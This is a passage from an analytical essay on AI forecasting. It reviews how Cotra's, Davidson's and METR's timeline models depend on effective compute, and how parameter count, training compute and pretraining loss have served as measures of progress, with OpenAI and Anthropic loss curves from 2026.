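| Both corrected | 10.7× | 11.7 |

Correcting both errors moves the date from about 2042 to about 2032, and correcting only the error about algorithms accounts for 8.5 of those ten years. As the first row shows, Cotra's median was later still because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025. At that pace, the twelve orders of magnitude would take until about 2049.

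Further corrections of the same kind would matter less. If effective compute grows 17-fold a year, the rate given earlier, the crossing takes 9.7 years, only two fewer than at 10.7-fold.

Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that a 2019 image-recognition network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, a 2012 network, to match its accuracy. Across six networks, the compute required halved about every 16 months. Cotra used a longer halving time, between two and 3.5 years, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not for a transformative model that nobody has built.

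This adjustment was reasonable but pushed the forecast in the wrong direction, though most of the error was already in the data. If she had used the 16-month figure unchanged, the crossing would have taken about 18 years, still five years longer than at the rate Epoch AI measured. Astral Codex Ten attributes the gap to the choice of task, because algorithms had improved much less on the easy task of matching AlexNet than on the hardest problems in AI.

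The ceilings would have been a problem even with the right rate. At threefold a year, algorithmic progress reaches a 100-fold ceiling in 4.2 years and a 1,000-fold ceiling in 6.3. A 2020 forecast with the correct rate and the same ceilings would therefore have shown algorithmic progress stopping in 2024 for the short-horizon anchor and in 2026 for the medium one.

Other forecasters did worse on the inputs that mattered most to the date. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked related questions of superforecasters, people with strong records on other topics. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that, in their median forecasts, the price of compute halved every 4.1 years and spending doubled every 8.4 years. They expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, but by Epoch AI's estimates, the cost had already passed that figure by 2023.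 Putting their answers into Cotra's model moved the median date to about 2090.

On algorithms, though, the superforecasters' halving time of 1.6 years was closer to the truth than Cotra's. Their question covered only image recognition, as did her main source. Their estimate made little difference to the model's output, probably in part because of the ceilings.

### Was the measure replaced?

No replacement took place between 2020 and 2025 by the definitions used for light bulbs. Developers still trained neural networks, more compute still made them better, and forecasters could still count that compute. Cotra's error was in the conversion factor, which rose faster than she had assumed.

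The closest historical parallel is the RAC horsepower rating, but the actual power behind each rated horsepower grew only about 4% a year, while the capability gained per FLOP grew threefold a year. Training compute alone would therefore have become a misleading way to compare AI systems much faster than rated horsepower did for British cars. Cotra's forecast had a separate term for algorithms as well as compute, and correcting that term removes most of the error.

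Astral Codex Ten points to one possible exception. METR's time horizon began to rise faster around 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which use more computation while answering. Cotra's model counts only training compute, so it leaves this out. Alexander thinks the effect is too small to show up over twelve orders of magnitude. The effect also cannot explain the error in growth, which was already large before 2024.

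Cotra's forecast assumed that progress would keep coming from larger training runs and that a multiplier on compute would describe better algorithms reasonably well. Both assumptions were far from obvious in 2020, and this structure held up for five years. Yet the forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Cotra had treated the rates of algorithmic progress and price decline as single values, so the final probabilities did not reflect how little she knew about them.

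### Davidson's model and the date of 2030

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson kept Cotra's method of estimating the requirement and added the effect of AI on its own development. He asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could perform all of them. His best guess was that this would require 10,000 times as much effective compute. That increase takes 7.2 years if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, and 3.9 years if it grows 10.7-fold.

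Davidson's model mainly adds feedback, which those figures leave out. In the model, impressive AI attracts investment, which pays for larger training runs. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes a "wakeup" point, after which investors take AI's potential seriously and spending accelerates. AI also takes over a growing share of research on chips and algorithms, so both improve faster. Alexander estimates that these effects together bring the median forward by about ten years, from 2053 to 2043.

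Davidson measures progress by the share of tasks that AI could automate, and his conversion factor is the effective compute needed to raise that share. He had to assume that all cognitive tasks lie on one scale of difficulty, and that the gap in effective compute between automating 20% and 100% of them stays the same whatever methods developers use. A technique that made hard tasks much easier without helping with simple ones would shrink that gap, and the model's date would be too late.

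Crox re-ran this model with newer inputs and arrived at 2030. The new date reflects both faster growth in compute and algorithms and a lower requirement for full automation, though Alexander presents it as the result of using Epoch AI's growth figures. Faster growth moved the date from 2040 to late 2034, and also lowering the requirement from 10³⁶ to about 2 × 10³² effective FLOP moved it to late 2028. The 2030 date is an average over several scenarios, in some of which cost slows growth.

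The lower requirement rests on Crox's estimate that the AI systems of late 2024 were built with about 10²⁷ effective FLOP and could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, with a plausible range of 1% to 10%. Davidson had put the gap between 1% and 100% automation at six orders of magnitude of compute, so Crox placed the 2024 systems on Davidson's curve to estimate the compute needed for full automation. He acknowledged that the evidence for 2.5% was thin and came mainly from METR's early tests and interviews with researchers.

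About half of the shift came from correcting the growth rate, which can be checked against data. The other half came from a new estimate of how much capability a given amount of effective compute produces. This is another conversion factor, and if Crox is right, the earlier estimate of it was wrong by a factor of 5,000.

A re-run with inputs chosen in 2025 can show which inputs caused the earlier date, but only later events can show whether AI will automate the economy in 2030. Alexander checks the date against what people in the field now expect, and it fits, but those people have seen the same growth figures. So far, the record supports Cotra's and Davidson's use of effective compute more than it supports any particular threshold.

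### Thirty-three parameters or eight

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) continues this line of work. It uses METR's time horizon to relate effective compute to what AI can do, instead of deriving the compute requirement from the brain. It then models a series of milestones, starting with an *automated coder* that can do all of a developer's programming. It also models *research taste*, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, because better choices would speed up progress even after AI does all the coding.

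This replaces a very uncertain conversion factor with one that METR has measured, at least for short tasks. The forecaster must then decide how the relationship continues. Suppose the time horizon now doubles in six months. Ten doublings would take five years at a steady pace, just over three years if each takes 10% less time than the one before, and eight years if each takes 10% more. Thomas Kwa of METR found that changing a parameter of this kind could move the model's date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

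Kwa built a smaller model to see how much of the result depended on such details. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) cuts the AI Futures model's 33 parameters to eight and leaves out the time horizon. It has two equations. The first describes research:

growth of S per year = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

S is the efficiency of algorithms, L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI has automated. As f rises, people concentrate on the tasks that remain, which increases their effective labour. This is Amdahl's law again. Automating half the tasks doubles effective labour, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and compute help, and β sets how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

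The second equation gives the automated share:

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E))

C × S is effective compute, E is the amount of it at which AI automates half the tasks, and σ is the S-shaped curve used earlier for benchmark scores. The constant v sets how quickly automation rises as effective compute grows.

A rough calculation comes close to the median date of 2032 in Kwa's full model. Kwa assumes that AI had automated between a quarter and a half of the tasks in January 2026. With a middle value of v, effective compute must grow about 3.5 million-fold for automation to rise from one third of the tasks to 99%. His starting rates are fivefold a year for algorithms and 2.6-fold for compute, or 13-fold together. If that rate stays constant, the growth takes 5.9 years and ends in late 2031. In the full model, compute grows more slowly after 2029, which makes the date later, and research speeds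 up, which makes it earlier.

With the same starting point and growth rate, varying the constant v across Kwa's range moves the date from early 2029, for the fastest automation, to late 2034, for the slowest. The rate of algorithmic progress matters less than it did for Cotra. Replacing fivefold with Epoch AI's threefold adds only about a year and a half, because effective compute grows quickly either way.

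In the model, compute contributes more to research than labour does. With middle values, a hundredfold increase in labour from automation speeds up research about 2.6-fold. Most of the growth in research output comes from the growing supply of compute.

Kwa made several assumptions that push the forecast date later, such as that AI never automates every task. But he describes the parameter values as educated guesses, some taken from other forecasts, and he spent about 15 hours on the project. He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. The AI Futures model agrees with his, but it adds less support than an independent model would, because both convert effective compute into automation and could be wrong together if that relationship changed.

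Nobody can test the model on the past either, because its main effect is AI speeding up AI research, and AI automated very little research before 2025. Measurements of the automated share are the most direct check available. In METR's *Notes*, Kwa argued in July 2026 that coding agents plausibly more than double what individual researchers at Anthropic get done, because contributors there merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. In the simple model, a doubling corresponds to half the tasks automated, the top of his range for January. His estimate covers one company and is inferred from code output, but it fits faster automation better than slower automation.

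### Deriving the time horizon from compute

Whitfill and colleagues also forecast from compute, but they predict METR's time horizon instead of the share of research that AI has automated. In their model, the logarithm of time horizon rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. They also model algorithmic progress, assuming that researchers find better algorithms mainly by running experiments, so progress depends on the compute available for experiments and gets harder as the easy ideas run out.

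If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency settles into steady growth as well, at λ/β times that rate. Here λ is how much extra experiments help and β is again how quickly ideas get harder to find. Training compute and algorithms both raise the time horizon, so

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where γ is the slope of the straight line and all growth rates are logarithmic. If γ, λ and β are constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

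From 2018 to 2025, OpenAI's research compute and the time horizon of its models grew at nearly the same rate, with the horizon doubling about every seven months. If compute took twice as long to double, the time horizon would double about every 14 months. Whitfill and colleagues applied this relationship to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. The date when AI would have a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person a month then moves from 2029 on the old trend to 2033. The date for an 80% chance is delayed by seven years, because that target is harder and more of the remaining progress falls in the period of slow growth.

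In this model, METR's trend was steady only because companies kept increasing compute at a steady rate. This contradicts a common reading of the trend, because a chart of time horizon against calendar years seems to show progress that would continue by itself.

The forecast works only if γ keeps its value beyond the range of the data, experiments keep taking a similar share of total compute, and researchers' labour does not limit progress. The last assumption rules out a *software-only singularity*, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without additional hardware. Automating research speeds up progress in Kwa's model but has no effect in the basic version of this one, because here algorithms improve only through experiments, and AI researchers would have to wait for the same computers. METR's *Notes* list newer work by Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, from July 2026, on whether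 the feedback from AI improving AI software could become strong enough to sustain itself.

Whichever assumption is right, the two forecasts will be hard to score with present tools. A month of full-time work is roughly 160 hours, ten times the longest time horizon that METR thinks its current tasks can measure reliably.

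## Has AI already outgrown some of its own measures?

METR's tasks are becoming too easy for the best models, which is a problem any test can have. AI developers have also changed how they build models, which has weakened some of the field's measures, as LEDs weakened watts as a measure of brightness. Parameter count was the first to weaken, in 2022. Forecasters still use training compute and pretraining loss, but neither captured much of what reasoning models added.

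### Parameter count

Around 2020, the headline number for a language model was its parameter count. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion a year later. In October 2021 Microsoft and Nvidia announced a model with 530 billion and put the figure in its name.

Research supported using parameter count as a measure. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published measurements of how pretraining loss falls as networks, data and compute grow. They concluded that a developer with ten times as much compute should make the network about five and a half times as large but use only about 1.8 times as much text. If everyone follows that advice, parameters and compute rise together, so either one works as a measure.

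People extrapolated parameter counts. In August 2021 the head of the chip company Cerebras told Wired that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters, almost 600 times as many as GPT-3. The claim spread widely, partly because 100 trillion is also a common estimate for the number of connections in a human brain. McCulloch had made the same kind of comparison with relays. OpenAI never published GPT-4's size, but the usual outside estimate is a little under 2 trillion parameters.

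In March 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind overturned the advice to favour model size. After training more than 400 models, they concluded that parameters and training text should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, which used about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on nearly five times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on almost every test.

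The table estimates training compute with the usual approximation of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | MMLU score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | 44% |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | 60% |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | 68% |
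| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7 × 10²³ | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion (37 billion active) | 14.8 trillion | 3 × 10²⁴ | 87% |

Meta's Llama 3 8B has about a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters, but it took roughly twice the compute to train and scored 23 points higher. Meta trained it on far more text than Chinchilla's rule recommends for a model of that size, because a small model is cheaper to run.

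DeepSeek-V3 has two parameter counts because it is a *mixture-of-experts* model. Its network contains many smaller networks, and a router sends each token through only a few of them. A forecaster who calculated its training compute from all 671 billion parameters would get a figure 18 times too high.

Compute remained a more useful measure through these changes. Gopher and Chinchilla used nearly the same amount of training compute, so a forecaster who tracked it only had to allow for a better training method.

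### Training compute after reasoning models

For GPT-3 and the models that followed it, pretraining took nearly all of the training compute, so it hardly mattered whether a forecaster counted pretraining compute or total training compute. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, began to change that in late 2024. In *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, AI Futures Project's best guess as an outsider is that OpenAI built such models by further training its existing base models on high-quality examples and problems that a computer can grade.

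A chart of compute can miss most of the growth in reinforcement learning. Suppose the reinforcement learning stage takes 1% as much compute as pretraining. A developer can make that stage 100 times larger while total training compute only doubles and pretraining compute doesn't change. Once the two stages are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the whole run 5.5 times larger. xAI's launch chart for Grok 4, in July 2025, already showed the two stages using about the same amount of compute. Some of the gain from reasoning models may therefore have been a one-off.

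Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer. The philosopher Toby Ord studied the charts OpenAI published with o1 of its scores on the AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American high-school students. The score rose with the logarithm of the compute used for reinforcement learning and of the compute used per answer, but about twice as steeply with compute per answer. Going from 20% to 80% took about 100 times as much compute per answer. Ord extrapolates that the same gain from reinforcement learning alone would take about 10,000 times as much compute.

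Ord also tried to separate the two effects with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that can run with or without extended reasoning. He treated the improvement from the previous Sonnet to 3.7 without reasoning as the effect of training, and the further improvement with reasoning switched on as the effect of longer answers. Longer answers accounted for most of the gain on three mathematics and science benchmarks. This method doesn't fully separate the effects, because reinforcement learning also taught the model to make good use of a long answer.

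A reasoning model's score depends on how long it runs, much as a jet's horsepower depends on airspeed. A forecast that gives each model one capability score must first fix the amount of inference compute.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, an unusually large pretraining effort, in February 2025. GPT-5 followed in August and was clearly more capable, but Epoch AI estimated that it took less training compute, even including reinforcement learning. Epoch AI thought extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model had become a better use of OpenAI's resources than extra pretraining. It expected this to be temporary, with GPT-6 probably using more compute again.

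Those are outside estimates, but in December 2026 McCandlish, by then a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often much less. The Chinese technology site 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that these include models that advanced the frontier. Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for Grok 4, a 2025 model, is at least five times as high.

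The disclosure matters for regulation because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶ FLOP as a threshold for frontier models. Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June 2026. The disclosure also matters for forecasts. McCandlish says outsiders tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. If they have overestimated training compute generally, the estimate that it grows fivefold each year may be too high.

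Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, went further. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever putting more than 10²⁶ FLOP into a single training run. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. If he is right, that is a bigger problem for Cotra's 2020 method, which depends on one very large training run, than for the method of Whitfill and colleagues, which also counts the compute used for experiments.

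Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined how much reasoning models changed the pace of progress, using four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks. For each measure, it compared eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. A flexible curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI fitted each curve only to earlier data and checked its predictions against the following months. It then added one more data point and repeated the test.

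On the first three measures, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers had not concentrated their reinforcement learning on that kind of work. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the trend hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers. Progress on work that is harder to grade may not have sped up as much.

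### Similar loss, very different models

Pretraining loss avoids some of the problems with compute because it reflects better algorithms as well as larger training runs. A more efficient training method lowers the loss even if the number of FLOP stays the same.

Pachocki describes pretraining as building a compressor, because a token that a model predicts well takes little space to store. He wants developers to share loss as a measure because, in 机器之心's summary, it reflects broad ability, saturates less easily than benchmarks and is available before reinforcement learning begins.

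OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. In his reply, Kaplan compared some of those figures with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of ECI. The scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3 are on the AECI scale, not the public ECI scale. The table uses the figures that 机器之心 took from the two companies' charts.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
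| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | unknown |

A loss of 0.904 means GPT-4o typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%, compared with about 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 probably have such similar losses because OpenAI built the reasoning models on the same base model or a close relative. If so, nearly all of the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 comes from what OpenAI did after pretraining and could not have been found by measuring the base model. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, but their AECI scores are 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

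Ranking models by loss can also put them in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan thinks loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound. If so, a forecaster could treat low loss as a warning that a model is capable but couldn't rely on high loss to rule that out.

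Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Claude Fable 5.1 scores 174.6 on AECI but 164 on the public index. Anthropic also tests Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones, so AECI is more reliable for comparing models from the same company than for comparing Claude with OpenAI's models.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other later training.

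That may slightly understate the improvement from pretraining. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If a new tokenizer cuts the same file into 10% fewer tokens, each token covers more text and is harder to predict. A model whose total loss on the file fell by 10% would then show no improvement per token. Measuring loss per character would avoid this problem.

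Raschka, looking at the same chart, finds it fascinating how well loss still tracks real-world performance. The two readings are compatible. Over the whole series, the newest models are the most capable and have the lowest loss, but for most of 2023 to 2025 a forecaster could have learned very little from loss about which models were getting better.

A forecaster could measure this gap by comparing models from different years that have the same loss. Suppose this year's best model scores 10 points higher on a benchmark than last year's best, and another new model with the same loss as last year's best scores 5 points higher. Someone who tracked only loss would then miss half of the progress.

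Even a perfect forecast of loss would not show what a model could do. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment on the chart that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Cotra's forecast had the same problem in converting FLOP to abilities.

### What a limit would do to loss

Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss, and stop at each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan agrees with publishing the data but objects to using loss alone as the limit. Given the figures above, a cap on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable.

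He also expects Goodhart's law to apply. According to 机器之心's account of his argument, a developer under a cap could make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. It could change how it reduces the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) near the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or let the test text differ in format from the training text. The finished model could be just as good after reinforcement learning, and customers don't pay for low loss. But a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about it to get a poor ECI score.

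Britain's horsepower tax gave carmakers the same incentive to make a product look weaker than it was.

### The break in early 2026

OpenAI's loss declined slowly for years, then began to fall quickly. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight segments to the data, leaving out the unreleased model, and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and METR's range is four to ten, according to the Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

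AI Impacts measures jumps in years of earlier progress, and on that scale this one is sizeable but not extreme. Nine months at the new rate lowers the loss by 0.117, which would have taken 5.3 years at the old rate. That puts OpenAI about 4.6 years ahead of its old trend, short of the ten years that AI Impacts required for a discontinuity. Still, a slowdown would have been less surprising, because loss has a floor above zero (nobody can predict code perfectly) and each further reduction normally takes a larger multiple of compute.

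The explanation with the biggest consequences is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. Shortly before OpenAI published its figures, Davidson (2026, *Updates from METR report*) argued from an earlier METR report that additional AI labour had already roughly doubled the speed of progress. He also thought some of the recent acceleration came from progress becoming easier, for example because of reinforcement learning.

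A doubling of research speed is too small to explain this break by itself. If loss fell in proportion to research speed, the rate would go from 0.022 to 0.044 a year, well short of 0.156. Even METR's lowest ratio, four, is twice what a doubling would produce. The relationship may not be proportional, since one good idea can make a much larger training run worthwhile, but research speed would have to have a much larger effect than Davidson's estimate suggests.

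In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw offers a more ordinary account. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw puts the gap between Spud and GPT-6.2 at five to six months, and cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four. OpenAI would therefore have had time to fix its problems, apply the accumulated research, and then scale up again with computers it already had. gw isn't certain this is right, but considers it the default explanation unless someone offers a better one.

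GPT-4.5 gives this account some support. It reached a loss of 0.876 in February 2025, and by Mowshowitz's reading GPT-5.5 scored about the same in 2026. OpenAI had evidently reached that level a year earlier with a larger model, but went back to smaller ones. From GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by 0.115 in about 21 months, or 0.066 a year. That is three times the old rate, but less than half the rate after the break. Part of the sevenfold figure therefore comes from how little the models released in between had improved.

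The break could also be partly a measurement artefact, a possibility Ord has raised. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits the sample of held-out text is small. All of that text is code, and Raschka mentions that developers adjust the share of code in the training mix. A company that trained on more code would get a lower loss on code without an equal improvement elsewhere. The tokenizer change can't explain the break, because it happened in 2024.

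Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would help to separate these explanations. If the 2026 models lie on the old curve, OpenAI has only used more training compute. If they lie below it, OpenAI has found better methods or better data, though the chart couldn't show whether people or AI systems found them.

### Anthropic's curve

Another company's data offer a partial test, because the effect of AI help with research should appear at any developer that uses it heavily. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve on 4 December 2026. Its losses were measured on different text, so only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable. The table shows some of the points that 机器之心 lists, with one date changed. The site places Fable 5.2 in September, but Anthropic released it on 9 November, according to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable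 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

| Anthropic model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
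| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, loss fell by about 0.020 a year. In the seven months from Mythos Preview to the release of Fable 5.2, it fell by 0.013, or about 0.022 a year, so the released models in the table show hardly any acceleration. If the second period ends at the unreleased November model instead, the rate is 0.043 a year, about twice the earlier rate.

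But that comparison mixes two kinds of dates. It dates the earlier models from their public release and the unreleased ones from months before they would reach the public. In August, three months before it released Fable 5.2, Anthropic had an internal model with almost the same loss. If the November internal model also takes three months to reach customers, it will come out ten months after Mythos Preview. The rate over that period would then be about 0.030 a year, one and a half times the old rate.

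METR's own reading is similar. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, but that the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. METR adds that part of the difference may come from the period before 2026, when OpenAI's loss was flat while Anthropic's kept falling.

This fits a backlog at OpenAI better than a sudden, industry-wide effect of AI on research. Kwa's figures on code output suggest that Anthropic's researchers also rely heavily on AI, yet Anthropic's loss curve bends only a little. AI may still have contributed something at both companies. If the backlog explanation is right, OpenAI's loss should fall more slowly again once the accumulated improvements run out. The unreleased model at 0.732 shows no sign of that yet.

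### Why ECI has no matching break

According to Techkoll, METR finds no break in ECI or its own METR Capability Index at the time of the sevenfold change in loss, although such a change might be expected to affect capability scores. OpenAI's AECI scores even rose more slowly when loss fell more. They rose by 22 points in 11 months (24 a year) from GPT-4o to o3, when loss barely moved, and by 27.4 points in 19 months (about 17 a year) from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, when loss fell by 0.141.

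GPT-4.5, which had no reasoning stage, had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored 10 points higher. At that rate, the drop in loss from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have added about 50 points, nearly twice the actual gain. Two models are a poor basis for estimating the rate, but the mismatch is large.

In a late-2026 post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist looks at each company's best ECI scores separately and finds that the overall frontier began advancing about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but that only OpenAI's models sped up then. Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor in late 2025 and have since caught up. If the second speedup had compounded the first, the frontier would now be advancing four times as fast as before 2024, and it isn't.

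nostalgebraist therefore suspects that Anthropic's acceleration was the same shift to large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving about a year late. Many people have attributed it to coding agents helping with research, but nobody explained OpenAI's earlier break that way, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. The data are sparse and noisy, as the post acknowledges. If the reading is right, the frontier of ECI is an envelope curve, with one company taking over from another, and it can look steady while each company's own trend bends.

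This explains the timing of the ECI breaks but not why OpenAI's large improvement in pretraining had so little visible effect. On 5 December 2026 Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation, which Techkoll describes. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from producing more output tokens. Both differences affect benchmark scores, and ECI and METR's index let models use output tokens flexibly.

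A made-up example shows how this could hide a break. Suppose OpenAI's models gain 17 points a year on the index. In one year, 2 points come from better prediction and 15 from better use of long answers. In the next, 10 come from prediction and 7 from long answers. Loss would fall much faster in the second year, while the index kept rising at the same rate.

The explanation works only if one source of progress slows down at about the time the other speeds up. A company with limited computers and staff might well cause this by moving them from reinforcement learning to pretraining, so the timing need not be a coincidence. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis in a research note, which goes through less review than its reports.

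This can also be tested with a benchmark that allows only short answers. If lower loss mainly improves what a model can do without a long chain of reasoning, that benchmark should show a break in 2026 even though ECI does not. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI found models can do more tasks without written-out reasoning as their loss falls, which is some evidence for the premise.

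## Can better algorithms be counted as extra compute?

Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress removes most of the error in Cotra's forecast. The correction treats a better training method as if it were more hardware. Whether that is valid depends on what researchers measure when they say that methods have become three or ten times as efficient.

### Measuring the saving

A researcher fixes a level of performance, such as a pretraining loss or benchmark score, and works out how much training compute each method needs to reach it. If the old method needs 6 × 10²³ FLOP and the new one needs 2 × 10²³, the ratio is 3. Researchers call this ratio the *compute-equivalent gain*, and it is the k in the earlier formula for shifted dates. The forecaster multiplies the compute actually used by this ratio, so a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP with the new method counts as 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute.

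Developers rarely train a frontier model twice to make this comparison, so most estimates come from models released in different years. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

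A simpler approach is to pick one level of capability and plot how much compute successive models needed to reach it. Few models sit at any one level, so the estimates can be implausible. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that saving repeated every month, the compute needed would fall about 240 million-fold in a year.

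Published estimates of algorithmic progress in pretraining run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including their error ranges. Epoch AI's best guess, which also covers later training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. If training compute also grows fivefold a year, covering the twelve orders of magnitude from GPT-3 to Cotra's medium-horizon anchor would take 12 years with twofold algorithmic progress and 5 years with fiftyfold.

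A more precise estimate would help only if a single number could describe the saving. In the equation used for light bulbs, a method that always saves a factor of k gives

ln C = a + b × ln(k × M) = (a + b × ln k) + b × ln M

This raises the line and leaves its slope b alone. Now suppose the new method has its own constant a′ and a steeper slope b′. To match what the new method does with compute M, the old method needs k times as much, where

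ln k = (a′ − a) / b + (b′ / b − 1) × ln M

The saving now grows with M. Effective compute works as a simple multiplier only if the old and new methods have the same slope and the saving is the same for every task.

Reasoning models don't meet the condition about tasks. OpenAI's o1 has the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o, so by that measure its additional training saved no compute. But Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that early reasoning models improved as much on hard science and mathematics questions as they would have with ten times the pretraining compute. Both figures are correct for what they measure, so a forecaster has to choose one before multiplying compute by it.

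### Transformers and LSTMs

The condition about scale is harder to check because it requires training old designs again at several sizes. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to find out where the gains between 2012 and 2023 came from. Ho and colleagues' estimate implied a total gain of about 22,000-fold.

They began with a small *Transformer*, the design behind nearly all current language models, and swapped its modern components for older ones. Most of the swaps changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. For example, the model needed 17% more compute with an older activation function (the formula that each unit of the network applies to its input) and 44% more with an older way of marking each token's position.

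The savings also did not multiply when the improvements were combined. Four improvements that should have produced a combined saving of 3.55-fold produced only 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in the original because the other parts don't suit it. Testing one component at a time therefore exaggerates what each contributed.

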